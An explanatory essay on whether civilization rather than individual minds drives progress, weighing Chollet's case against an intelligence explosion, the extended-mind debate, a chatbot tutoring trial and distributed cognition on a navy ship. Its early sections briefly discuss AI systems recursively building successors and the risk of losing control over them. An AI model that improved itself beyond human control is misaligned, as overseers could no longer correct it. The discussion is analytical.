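# Civilization as a thinking system, and whether better individual minds would change its progress

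## The claim and the argument built on it

People solve hard problems with the help of writing, numerals somebody else invented, instruments, computers, organisations and the discoveries of earlier generations. Some writers conclude that civilization, meaning people together with their tools, records and institutions, is what makes progress. On this view, individual minds are parts of a larger system, and better parts, including artificial ones, might not much change how the system progresses. Whether that last step holds matters to anyone forecasting what very capable AI would do.

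The board game Go gives a simple case of what a person loses when the help goes. Players have built up a vast stock of recorded games, and future masters learn as children from people who are already much stronger. Now picture somebody with as much natural talent as any master but no records, no teachers and no trained opponents, who has to work out the whole art alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, used this example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He would not expect such a person to win a competition match against a first-dan professional, the lowest professional rank, although the brain is as good as it ever was. (Yudkowsky meant the example as ammunition for the other side, since a program called AlphaGo Zero did work out the art alone, in three days.)

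Civilization is a problem-solving system in its own right, according to François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras and later co-founded ARC Prize, which sets reasoning tests for AI systems. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that individuals can solve only fairly narrow problems, partly because a lifetime is short and working memory is small, and that civilization handles the larger ones. He described it as running on a network of brains and also on books, computers, the internet and institutions. He said science is already a superhuman problem solver, because it settles questions that no single scientist could.

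### The intelligence explosion

Chollet was arguing against an idea that the British statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints the opening of Chollet's essay, which begins with a quotation from Good. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

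Later versions of the argument start with a less capable machine. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for the system that begins the process, and Chollet describes it as a machine only slightly better than people at solving problems in general. It would design a better AI, which would design a better one, and the resulting systems would soon exceed human ability by orders of magnitude. "Intelligence explosion" now refers to any process in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace. AI companies take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the company's own work from people writing code on laptops to agents that write and edit entire files. It describes how systems that fully build their own successors could bring enormous benefits and a heightened risk of losing control.

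Good compares the machine with individual men, and it beats any one of them, however clever. But no one man ever designed a computer from nothing. Chollet's argument starts from the possibility that a machine could outdo every individual designer and still fall short of the firms, textbooks, chip factories and colleagues that together produce computers.

### Chollet's argument

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay passage by passage. The passages that MIRI reprinted with his replies contain four premises and a conclusion:

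1. **Problem-solving ability lies mostly in external, collective tools.** People's abilities, Chollet wrote, "do not reside primarily in our biological brains".
2. **That system already improves itself.** Science produces technology, and technology such as computers and the internet makes science faster. The loop "has been in action for a long time".
3. **Brains are not its bottleneck.** A bottleneck is an input that limits the output however much the other inputs grow. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process".
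4. **Its progress is roughly linear.** Each period adds about as much as the one before.
5. **So better brains will not change it qualitatively.** They will affect the loop "no more than any previous intelligence-enhancing technology".

Chollet supports the premise about external tools mostly with thought experiments. A gifted person born ten thousand years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few intellectual challenges. A smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He also cites feral children, who he thinks do not develop human intelligence, though he concedes that the evidence is scarce. Vinding makes the related point in *When Machines Improve Machines* that a competent head on a body without arms or legs will not escape a lion. All of these cases illustrate dependence by describing what happens when the surroundings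 are missing. Concluding "mostly" would also require some way to compare what the brain contributes with what everything else does.

Chollet illustrates his claim about bottlenecks with a factory, where speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise output if the stations along it cannot keep up. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he applied the same reasoning to very clever people today. He said Einstein achieved what he did because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have stayed a patent clerk. Chollet suspects that many people alive today are about as clever but have never had such an opportunity.

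Chollet moves between two claims. The first is that brains do not limit progress now. The second is that whenever one part of a system with many interdependent parts improves, another part becomes the new bottleneck. If the first claim is true, better brains achieve nothing, but if only the second is true, they help until something else limits progress.

The premise of linear progress is empirical. Chollet thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Over the same century, the number of scientists and their money and computing power rose exponentially, so science uses exponentially more resources to produce a steady output. He says people who see exponential progress are counting papers and patents, which track how many people work in science but are a poor measure of how much they discover. He attributes the steady output partly to friction. The early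 workers in a field make the easy discoveries, and their successors have more to learn before they can contribute, more colleagues to keep in touch with, and more expensive experiments to run. His second explanation is that researchers expect linear progress and adjust their effort to it, much as a market would. When investment drops and progress slows, easier discoveries are left unclaimed and somebody steps in to make them. Other writers dispute that progress has been linear.

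These premises form two arguments. The argument from the track record is that a self-improving system has existed for centuries without exploding, so a new one probably will not explode either. The argument from mechanism is that brains do not set the pace of progress, so changing them will not change that pace. The first argument depends on the second more than it first appears to, because schools, instruments and libraries changed greatly over those centuries while the biological brain stayed about the same. The record therefore shows how civilization progresses when brains do not change. Someone who thinks brains do set the pace can accept the whole record, including linear progress, and still expect something different once brains improve.

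It is also unclear whether an AI system would count as a brain or a tool in Chollet's argument. His conclusion is about "better brains", but he also says that civilization will use future AIs to keep expanding what its AIs can do, which makes them sound like one more collective tool. If they are tools, then by his first premise they belong to the part of civilization that has most of the problem-solving ability, and it would be odd to expect little from improving them. He can answer that tools have been improving all along and progress stayed linear anyway, but that answer works only as long as AI resembles the earlier tools in the respects that matter.

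Chollet claims less for the argument than his critics sometimes assume. He told Fridman that it was "not like a mathematical proof of anything" and that he wanted to question a dominant narrative.

### Later statements and other versions

In more recent statements, Chollet still emphasizes tools, but he also thinks human intelligence is already near its upper limit. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio measures how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further polishing eventually makes little difference. He expects machines to have more speed, memory and recall, but regards these as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

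This is a stronger position than that of the 2017 essay, which left open that minds could become much better but denied that it would matter. The newer post also leaves minds little room to improve, at least in the one respect that Chollet counts as intelligence. Towell agrees that talk of "10,000 IQ" is meaningless but objects to the part about tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can relate only about seven at a time and so can't see a pattern that exists only across all 500. If that is right, external storage makes up for a poor memory but not for a narrow span of attention. How much this limit matters depends on how many important problems involve such patterns. Towell gives protein folding as an example but does not try to count them.

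Chollet applied the bottleneck premise to current AI in a May 2024 comment that Willison (2024) recorded. He said that using large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) to generate a hundred times more papers would slow science down, because research isn't held back by a shortage of wordy, low-quality papers. Few people would disagree about bad papers, but the remark leaves open what a hundred times more good researchers would do.

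The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar position in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", which *The New Yorker* published in March 2021. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang examines the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion and finds the idea less plausible the more closely he looks at them. Chiang's central claim is that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilization as a whole, not in individuals. That claim is compatible with slow, fast or accelerating improvement. In *Until Its Time Comes*, De Vries mostly agrees with Chiang about where the improvement happens but rejects the essay's conclusion.

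Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, had already treated a trained person and their language, tools and methods as a single problem-solving system in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He drew the opposite practical lesson, that if the whole system does the thinking, engineers should deliberately improve the whole system and use each improvement to make the next one.

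### What "unchanged" could mean

Someone who says better minds would leave progress "unchanged" might be denying any of several things. Suppose, for illustration, that an index of technology has been growing by 2% a year and stands at 100 in the year much better minds arrive. Four things could happen next.

| Path | Growth per year | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2% throughout | 122 | 149 | 221 |
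| Temporary speed-up | 4% for ten years, then 2% again | 148 | 180 | 268 |
| Permanent speed-up | 4% throughout | 148 | 219 | 480 |
| Acceleration | 4% in the first decade, doubling every decade | 148 | 320 | about 22,600 |

In a temporary speed-up, progress is faster for a time and then returns to its old growth rate from a higher level. The index stays about 21% above the path it would otherwise have followed, so it reaches each later level roughly ten years early. In a permanent speed-up, the growth rate rises and stays higher. In an acceleration, the growth rate keeps rising, which corresponds to an intelligence explosion.

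Three of the four paths are identical for the first ten years. A doubled growth rate measured in year five would rule out "no effect", but it wouldn't show which of the other three paths was under way. Telling them apart requires knowing something about the mechanism, such as whether a new bottleneck is about to take hold.

Chollet's wording fits more than one row. Taken literally, the bottleneck premise means that brains limit nothing, so better brains would have no effect. Yudkowsky reads him this way, and objects that nothing we observe supports the conclusion that brains running ten times faster would leave the rate of technological advance the same. But when Fridman asked why science could not at least speed up slightly, Chollet replied that one can "absolutely accelerate any problem solving process", an exchange also included in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*. He denied the explosion,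 using the analogy of a device whose engine pushes harder the more the device accelerates, but which friction holds to some top speed in air. At that top speed, though, the device may well be going much faster than it was before, which would be a permanent speed-up.

The word "linear" is even more open to interpretation. An index that gains a fixed 2 points a year goes from 100 to 180 in forty years. If better minds raised the gain to 20 points a year, the index would reach 900. Progress would still be linear, so in one sense nothing would have changed qualitatively, but civilization would make ten years' worth of the old progress every year. Most people would call that a very large change. Chollet's conclusion excludes acceleration, and how much else it excludes depends on which of his premises hold, and in what form.

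Different evidence bears on each part of the argument. Whether problem-solving ability lies mostly outside the head depends on how groups and institutions solve problems, and on what books, notation and machines contribute. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers count some of these tools as literal parts of a person's thinking. How knowledge builds up across generations bears on the premise that civilization already improves itself. The claim that brains are not the bottleneck has to fit what differences between individual minds have done so far and what limits the effect of better researchers. The argument over linear progress also concerns those limits. Extending the conclusion from human brains to AI raises further questions: what changes when firms can manufacture researchers, whether AI minds depend on human civilization in the way human minds do, and what has happened where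 people have already put AI to work. How much, if anything, the view of tools as parts of the mind can show about progress is a separate question.

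## How books, notation and machines enter a person's thinking

Chollet's premise that problem-solving ability lies mostly in external tools is hard to check for a whole civilization, but we can check it line by line for a calculation on paper. For example, few people can reliably multiply 347 by 86 in their heads, but most people who went to school can do it with pencil and paper.

1. Write 347 and put 86 beneath it, units under units.
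2. Multiply by the 6, working from the right. 6 × 7 is 42, so write 2 and carry 4. 6 × 4 is 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, so write 8 and carry 2. 6 × 3 is 18, and the 2 makes 20. The row reads 2082.
3. Multiply by the 8. It stands for 80, so write a 0 at the right-hand end first. 8 × 7 is 56, so write 6 and carry 5. 8 × 4 is 32, and the 5 makes 37, so write 7 and carry 3. 8 × 3 is 24, and the 3 makes 27. The row reads 27760.
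4. Add the two rows column by column to get 29842.

The page stores both original numbers, the carried digits and the two rows. The person recalls six products from the times table, does some small additions and keeps track of which step comes next, rarely holding more than three digits in mind at once. Without paper, they would have to remember 2082 throughout the third step, along with 347, 86 and whatever they were carrying.

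The notation helps too. The 8 in 86 means 80 because of its position, so multiplying by 80 uses the same small table as multiplying by 8, with a zero added. This procedure doesn't work in Roman numerals, where the problem is CCCXLVII times LXXXVI. A modern pupil has an easier problem than a Roman with an equally good brain because people developed better notation centuries ago. Most people would fail without paper, but even with it, somebody has to work out each digit.

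### Turning shapes in Tetris

Paper mainly stores information, but some outside aids also do some of the processing. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) describe an example from the video game Tetris. Shapes fall one at a time down a narrow screen, and the player scores by packing them into complete rows. The player can slide a shape sideways, drop it, or press a key to turn it by 90 degrees. The game speeds up as the score rises, leaving no time for wasted key presses.

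Yet players pressed the turn key more often than they seemed to need to. If they decided where a shape should go before turning it, a shape with four distinct orientations would need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns equally often, or 1.5 on average, but players turned the shapes more than that. Occasionally they began turning a shape within 100 milliseconds of its appearing, before all of it had come into view, when they could hardly have picked a place for it.

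Kirsh and Maglio think that turning a shape on the screen saves the player from turning it mentally. A turn on the screen takes as little as 100 milliseconds, and they allow another 200 for choosing the key. They estimate that the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in the head. This rough estimate comes from a pilot test with three players, who saw two shapes side by side and pressed a button to indicate whether they matched or were mirror images. The reaction times include looking at both shapes, comparing them and pressing the button, so the mental turning alone probably takes less time, and the true saving may be a good deal smaller than the figures suggest.

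The early turns are better evidence because they don't depend on those timings. At medium speed a shape falls one square every 150 milliseconds, and turning it exposes the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting would. Players were more likely to turn a shape early when the visible part fitted several shapes and its column didn't help identify it. In interviews, none of them reported noticing that shapes start in different columns. A player who turns a shape before knowing what it is can't be trying to put it in its final position. Kirsh and Maglio call such moves epistemic actions, which change the world to make thinking faster, easier or more reliable.

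In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, a follow-up study of people learning Tetris, Maglio and Kirsh found that players undid a growing share of their own moves as they improved, even though they also got faster. At least in Tetris, training the brain partly means learning to make better use of the keyboard.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that tools can be part of a person's thinking, although they are usually described as only helping the brain to think. They compare three people who have to judge whether shapes fit. The first rotates the shapes in their head, the second presses a button to rotate them, and the third, some time in the future, has a brain implant that rotates them as fast as the button would. Using the implant seems to be thinking just as much as ordinary imagination is. The button performs the same computation as the implant,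 and the only obvious difference is that it does so outside the skull.

From this they draw a general rule, now known as the parity principle. If a part of the world works as a process that we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head, then it is part of the person's thinking. The resulting view is extended cognition: things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's thinking. (A footnote lists the authors in order of how strongly they believe the central thesis. Clark comes first.)

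Clark and Chalmers's best-known example extends their claim from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as memory guides Inga's. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even though nothing inside his body would have been different before he read the entry.

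Clark and Chalmers reject the obvious alternative, that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook and learns where the museum is when he reads it. They say this explanation takes "one step too many", because nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her own memory, and Otto uses his notebook as constantly as she uses her memory. Otto could lose the notebook or be unable to read it in the dark, but they reply that Inga could suffer brain damage and can't consult her memory while asleep, and nobody concludes that she has no beliefs.

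They don't let in everything a person might consult. The notebook counts because it meets four conditions:

- Constancy: Otto rarely acts without consulting it when its contents would matter.
- Access: he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- Trust: he automatically accepts what he finds there.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

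Clark and Chalmers regard the first three as crucial. They are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since a person might acquire a belief by subliminal perception without consciously accepting it.

### A library, a search engine and a chatbot

Very little of civilization's written record would pass these tests. The table applies them to a typical user, and a few entries are debatable.

| Resource | Constancy | Access | Trust | Past endorsement |
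|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Library | No | No, it takes a trip and a search | Depends on the book | Only for books already read and accepted |
| Search engine on a phone | For some kinds of question | Yes, with a connection | Partly, since the user picks among results | Mostly no |
| Chatbot | For heavy users | Yes, with a connection | Varies a lot | No for new answers |

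In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their tests for being part of a person's mind, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Phones have since made that reliance and skill common, but have had less effect on trust. They haven't helped the internet meet the requirement that the person has endorsed the information in the past, because most search results are new to the person searching. A person's own notes on the same phone meet the tests far better.

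The notebook test is a problem for anyone who wants to use Otto to support Chollet, because it places nearly all of the books and web pages Chollet means outside any given reader's mind. They can still be enormously useful to the reader, but the argument then has to rest on their usefulness.

A chatbot also differs from Otto's notebook because it composes its answer when somebody asks, and may give a different one the next time. Otto's entry exists before he looks, so it makes sense to credit him with the belief in advance. A chatbot is more like the Tetris key, which performs an operation for the user, and the parity principle can apply to operations without the notebook conditions. But the key does one small step under the player's control, whereas a chatbot may do the whole job, and then it is about as natural to say that the user asked somebody else. Clark and Chalmers accept that other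 people can be parts of one's mind too, and mention a long-standing partner and an accountant. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces a separate concept for what people do with generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request), with drawing and writing as its examples.

Clark expects some AI systems to qualify as part of a person's mind. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, he said that outside information counts as part of the mind when it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows, and that people will get used to this as AI becomes more personalized. An assistant that had kept someone's notes and letters for ten years would be a much stronger candidate than a chatbot they were using for the first time.

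Dropping the past-endorsement condition would let more chatbots count as part of a person's mind, but it would also make the mind very large. Someone who trusts a telephone directory and always has it at hand would believe every number in it. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat. Keeping the condition avoids the bloat, but then what gets into the mind depends on the brain's endorsement, which is close to what opponents of the view thought all along.

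### Being coupled and being a part

Opponents object that a tool can affect thinking without being part of the mind. Switching off a reading lamp at night stops the reading, just as an injury to the brain's visual areas would, yet nobody thinks the lamp is part of the reader's mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of arguing that something must be part of a thinking process because it is coupled to that process, meaning that each affects the other. They complain in the same chapter that Clark had not answered the charge.

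Adams and Aizawa also argue that genuine cognitive states "must involve intrinsic, non-derived content", a test that a notebook fails. The ink marks "53rd Street" derive their content from a convention, because they mean what they do through English speakers' use of them. A brain state doesn't get its meaning from anyone's agreement. Piredda (2017), who defends the opposing view in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, explains that Adams and Aizawa grant that thinking could extend outside the head but deny that it does.

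Clark replies to the charge of fallacy by claiming that the coupled notebook is part of a larger system that thinks, as a neuron is. He doesn't claim that coupling makes the notebook itself think, and a single neuron doesn't think either. As for content, people can picture a diagram whose meaning is purely conventional, and that picture seems to be part of their thinking. Adams and Aizawa also need to explain how brain states get their meaning without convention, and philosophers have not agreed on an explanation.

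The reply about neurons seems right, but it doesn't explain the lamp. To explain it, Clark needs the further conditions about access and trust, or similar ones. How many conditions to impose, and how strictly, looks like a matter of judgement.

Rupert's objection is simpler and more useful for forecasting. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, describes the extended view as the claim that mental states include things in the environment as parts. He contrasts it with embedded cognition, a more conservative reading of the same facts, which holds that thinking depends heavily on outside things but does not include them as parts. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* likewise says the two views differ only in whether parts of the environment are literally parts of the mind. An embedded theorist can accept the Tetris timings and Otto's movements, and describe them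 as a brain using a keyboard and a notebook.

Inner and outer memory behave differently, which favors the conservative reading. A telephone number someone has used for years interferes with learning its replacement, but in a notebook the owner can cross out the old number and read the new one as easily as any other. A psychologist who treated both as memory would find few laws that cover them. The conservative reading also readily explains why Otto gets stuck on a dark street when Inga doesn't. Clark and Chalmers can reply that for most of Otto's day, mentioning the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of what he does, and that a broader notion of belief would pick out what matters in explaining action.

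Later work on the extended mind responds that the differences between inner and outer resources are useful. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark on hybrid processes whose inner and outer contributions are "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency* quotes Clark as saying that people use instruments, media and notations to "complement" what they have by nature. Paper, for example, is useful in long multiplication because, unlike memory, it keeps the digits where somebody put them.

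This describes the role of tools better than the parity principle does, but it also makes that principle less useful as a test. If an outside part need not resemble anything in the head, we can't count it as part of thinking on the grounds that we would call it thinking if it were in the head. The argument for counting it then depends on how closely the inside and outside parts work together, which is the step Adams and Aizawa objected to.

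### Whether the dispute matters for better minds

As an invented example, suppose the multiplication takes a person 40 seconds, with 20 spent writing and 20 spent recalling and adding. If the brain worked twice as fast, the job would take 30 seconds, and the person could do a third more multiplications in an hour. An infinitely fast brain would only double output, because the writing would still take 20 seconds. Counting the pencil and paper as part of the person's mind changes none of these figures. Clark and Rupert disagree about what to call the time spent writing, but a forecaster needs to know how long it is.

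A better brain would probably not keep to the written method, though the example assumes it would. A good mental calculator notices that 347 is 3 less than 350, multiplies 350 by 86 to get 30,100, and subtracts 3 × 86, or 258, to get 29,842 without writing anything down. The 20 seconds of writing limit only brains that need to write. Clark and Chalmers remark that people would have divided the work between head and world differently if their brains had been different. If so, how present brains use paper is a poor guide to what better ones could do. A better brain might also rely more on its tools, as the improving Tetris players did.

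People's dependence on tools doesn't settle whether better brains would increase their output. Let B be the quality of the brain and T the quality of the tools, with both starting at 1. If output equals the smaller of the two, doubling B achieves nothing until T improves. If output equals B × T, doubling B doubles output. In both cases, removing the tools reduces output to zero. A person who is helpless without books and instruments could therefore be in either situation, and we can't tell which from thought experiments about Otto or people stranded in the jungle.

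The extended view doesn't imply that brains have become minor parts, either. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark as saying that the organism, and within it the brain, "remains the core and currently the most active element". *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion*, which is sympathetic to the view, reports that he admits it may not be provable by observation, even in principle. The view could still change how psychologists work, or how courts treat somebody who destroys Otto's notebook, but it can't provide the number needed for a forecast.

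### Generative AI and people's own skill

Clark has since applied the idea to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He writes that it is people's "basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" that fluidly take in non-biological resources. He thinks that recognizing this should change how people regard the threats and promises of AI.

Experiments can investigate what happens to the brain's own contribution when a machine takes over much of the work. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) argue from an extended-mind perspective that generative AI risks making students less active thinkers. The best-known experimental evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy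 of Sciences* in 2025.

Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in a randomized trial in the autumn of 2023. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, together covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and the students then worked on practice problems. Finally, they took an exam without books or laptops, in which every question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

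Only the practice period differed between the groups. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. A second group also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but included correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are derived from estimates in the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

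| Group | Practice problems, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. Everyone's scores were low, so the percentages sound larger than the point differences. The 17% fall was about five points out of 100.

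Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the fall in exam scores. The first is that the chatbot's mistakes misled the students. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If these mistakes had caused the fall, scores should have dropped most on exam questions whose practice versions the chatbot got wrong most often. The researchers found no clear sign of this for logical errors, which were much more common than other errors. They favour the second explanation, that students relied on the chatbot and skipped the work from which they would have learned.

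If students learned less because they copied answers, better models won't remove the problem. Newer systems make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4, but a student can learn just as little by copying a correct answer. The students also misjudged the effect. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

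The trial compared practice with AI to practice with books and notes. Neither group had this help in the exam, which came directly after the practice and covered the same topic. The AI group's lower scores therefore show that those students learned less from the session. The trial didn't test whether AI erodes skills people already have, though it is sometimes taken to show that.

Other results suggest that much depends on the form the help takes. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that, among 274 participants, mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, against 1.85% with no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from those with ChatGPT's help. A more recent working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), is less encouraging, though it has not yet been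 peer reviewed. FutureEd describes it as adding to the evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning.

On the extended mind view, it matters whether the help remains available. Otto would also do badly in an exam without his notebook, but it would be odd to conclude that the notebook had harmed him. Someone who will always have a reliable chatbot can reasonably care more about the 48% gain in practice than the 17% loss in the exam. But people who must check a chatbot's work need the skill that the GPT Base students failed to acquire, and so does anyone who loses the connection. Clark told New Scientist that he sees offloading as neither good nor bad in itself, but worries about how vulnerable people become if the online services they think with stop working.

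## How groups and institutions solve problems

Otto consults his notebook alone, but most of what Chollet credits to civilization takes many people, and often none of them could describe the whole job. A ship's crew working out the ship's position is a good small example, because the job takes about three minutes and much of it happens out loud or on paper. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins came across it more or less by accident in 1980, when he boarded a US Navy ship to study the people who ran its steam engines. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) recounts this and analyses the navigation team as a single computing system. This approach became known as distributed cognition, the study of people, tools and procedures as one system that carries out a cognitive task.

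### One position fix on a navy ship

One person can navigate a ship alone in open water. Near land, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre, a team takes over because the computation "may exceed the capabilities of any individual" (Hutchins, 1993, *Learning to navigate*). On the ship Hutchins calls the *Palau*, up to ten people work together to fix the ship's position, usually every three minutes (Keller and Bazerman, 1996, *Review Symposium*).

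1. Two sailors stand outside, one on each side of the ship, with a telescopic sight called an alidade. At an announced moment they sight three landmarks and read off the bearing of each, which is its compass direction in degrees.
2. They report the three numbers over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. The plotter sets each bearing on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. If the bearing is right, the ship is somewhere on that line.
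4. The three lines cross to form a small triangle, which the team takes as the ship's position.

Another sailor measures the depth of the water at the same time, and the team occasionally compares the result with radar and other instruments.

No one on a ship's navigation team does the whole computation. The sailors outside convert the directions of landmarks into three-digit numbers, and the plotter turns the numbers back into directions without needing to see the landmarks. The navigator understands every step but isn't aware of everything happening at any given moment. People who aren't on board did much of the work in advance. Surveyors measured where the landmarks are and somebody drew them to scale, so the plotter can draw a few pencil lines instead of doing a page of trigonometry.

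Finding the ship's speed takes even less thought. Hutchins (2007), in *Enaction, imagination, and insight*, explains the "three-minute rule" for doing this. The number of hundreds of yards a ship travels in three minutes equals its speed in knots (nautical miles per hour), so a ship that has moved 1,500 yards is doing 15 knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards is very nearly a twentieth of a nautical mile. Hutchins adds that nearly all navigators can use the rule but few know why it works.

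### How the team catches mistakes

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error on the ships they observed, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them. Someone who saw only the final positions wouldn't have suspected many mistakes.

The plotting procedure catches some bearing errors. Two lines are enough to give a position, so the third serves as a check, and a wrong bearing makes the triangle formed by the three lines bigger. Suppose a sailor reads 047 instead of 057 for a landmark two nautical miles away. The line then misses the ship's true position by about 700 yards, which is hard to overlook. A mistake of one degree moves the line only about 70 yards and could easily pass for ordinary imprecision.

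People catch other mistakes because they watch and overhear one another. A novice, asked how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour by 4 p.m., marked a point four hours' sailing from the harbour, too far away to return in time. A more experienced quartermaster happened to be watching and objected. Novices start by taking bearings and later move on to the jobs that use them, so whoever receives a bad bearing has usually taken bearings and knows how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned this arrangement. Some ships also have an evaluator, whose only job is to check the computations.

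Sailors taking bearings often treat them as strings of digits and miss errors they would notice if they thought about directions. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving them a compass display that shows the full circle, which is a case for improving the tool rather than the brain. Heavy workloads may also let more errors through, because tired people make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for noticing other people's.

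The same double effect should work in reverse for better sailors. Suppose 5% of bearings are wrong and the rest of the team misses 5% of those errors. One bearing in 400 then gets through uncorrected. If better sailors made half as many mistakes, it would be one in 800. They would probably also notice more of each other's mistakes, and if they missed half as many, it would be one in 1,600. A good checking procedure makes the team far more reliable than its members, but the team's reliability still depends on their ability.

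Hutchins says that groups must have cognitive properties that depend on how they are organized and can't be predicted from the properties of their members. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the members' properties don't matter much.

### Prices and courts

The *Palau*'s team works within earshot or over an intercom. Institutions can do something similar for people who never meet, and over much longer periods.

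The economist Friedrich Hayek described the best-known case in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose a source of tin dries up and the price rises from $20 to $25 a kilo. The higher price leads users to cut back, even if they don't know why it rose. A manufacturer who can switch to another metal for an extra $3 a kilo will now do so, while one who would have to pay an extra $12 will keep buying tin. The tin goes to those who find it hardest to replace, although nobody has compared their needs. Hayek quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilization advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them, which also fits the three-minute rule.

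Hayek argued that central planners would fail because they lack facts that only people on the spot know, such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is half empty, and not because they are stupid. This may be the best support for Chollet among theories of institutions. When facts are scattered, a cleverer mind at the centre gains little until the facts reach it. The argument applies less to cleverer minds everywhere else, because although a higher price for tin gives manufacturers a reason to look for a substitute, one of them still has to think of it.

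In *Mental Institutions* (2009), the philosopher Shaun Gallagher and Anthony Crisafi compare somebody who judges a dispute using only her own sense of fairness with somebody who uses the rules, evidence and procedures of a legal system. They think anyone who counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind should also count the legal system as part of the second person's. They use "mental institutions" to mean institutions that people think with and that make some kinds of thinking possible. An English judge, for example, may find that a promise isn't binding because it lacks "consideration", meaning that the other side gave nothing in return. The judge couldn't reach that verdict by reflection alone, because it depends on a body of contract law.

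Courts also carry reasoning across generations. A judge follows precedents set by earlier judges, some of them long dead, and adds a decision that later judges must consider. The lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi describes law as "a system for organising reasoning under uncertainty across time" in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). Like the evaluator on a ship, appeal judges review decisions that somebody else made, but they are far slower and usually see only the mistakes that somebody is willing to pay to contest.

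A legal system fails most of the tests that Otto's notebook passes for counting as part of a person's mind. A judge may distrust a precedent, and may never have read it before the case. Gallagher argues in *The Socially Extended Mind* (2013) that the tests are too strict. But dropping them brings back the problem of the reading lamp, because the court's heating could then count as part of the judge's mind simply because the judge depends on it.

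### Whether a group really thinks

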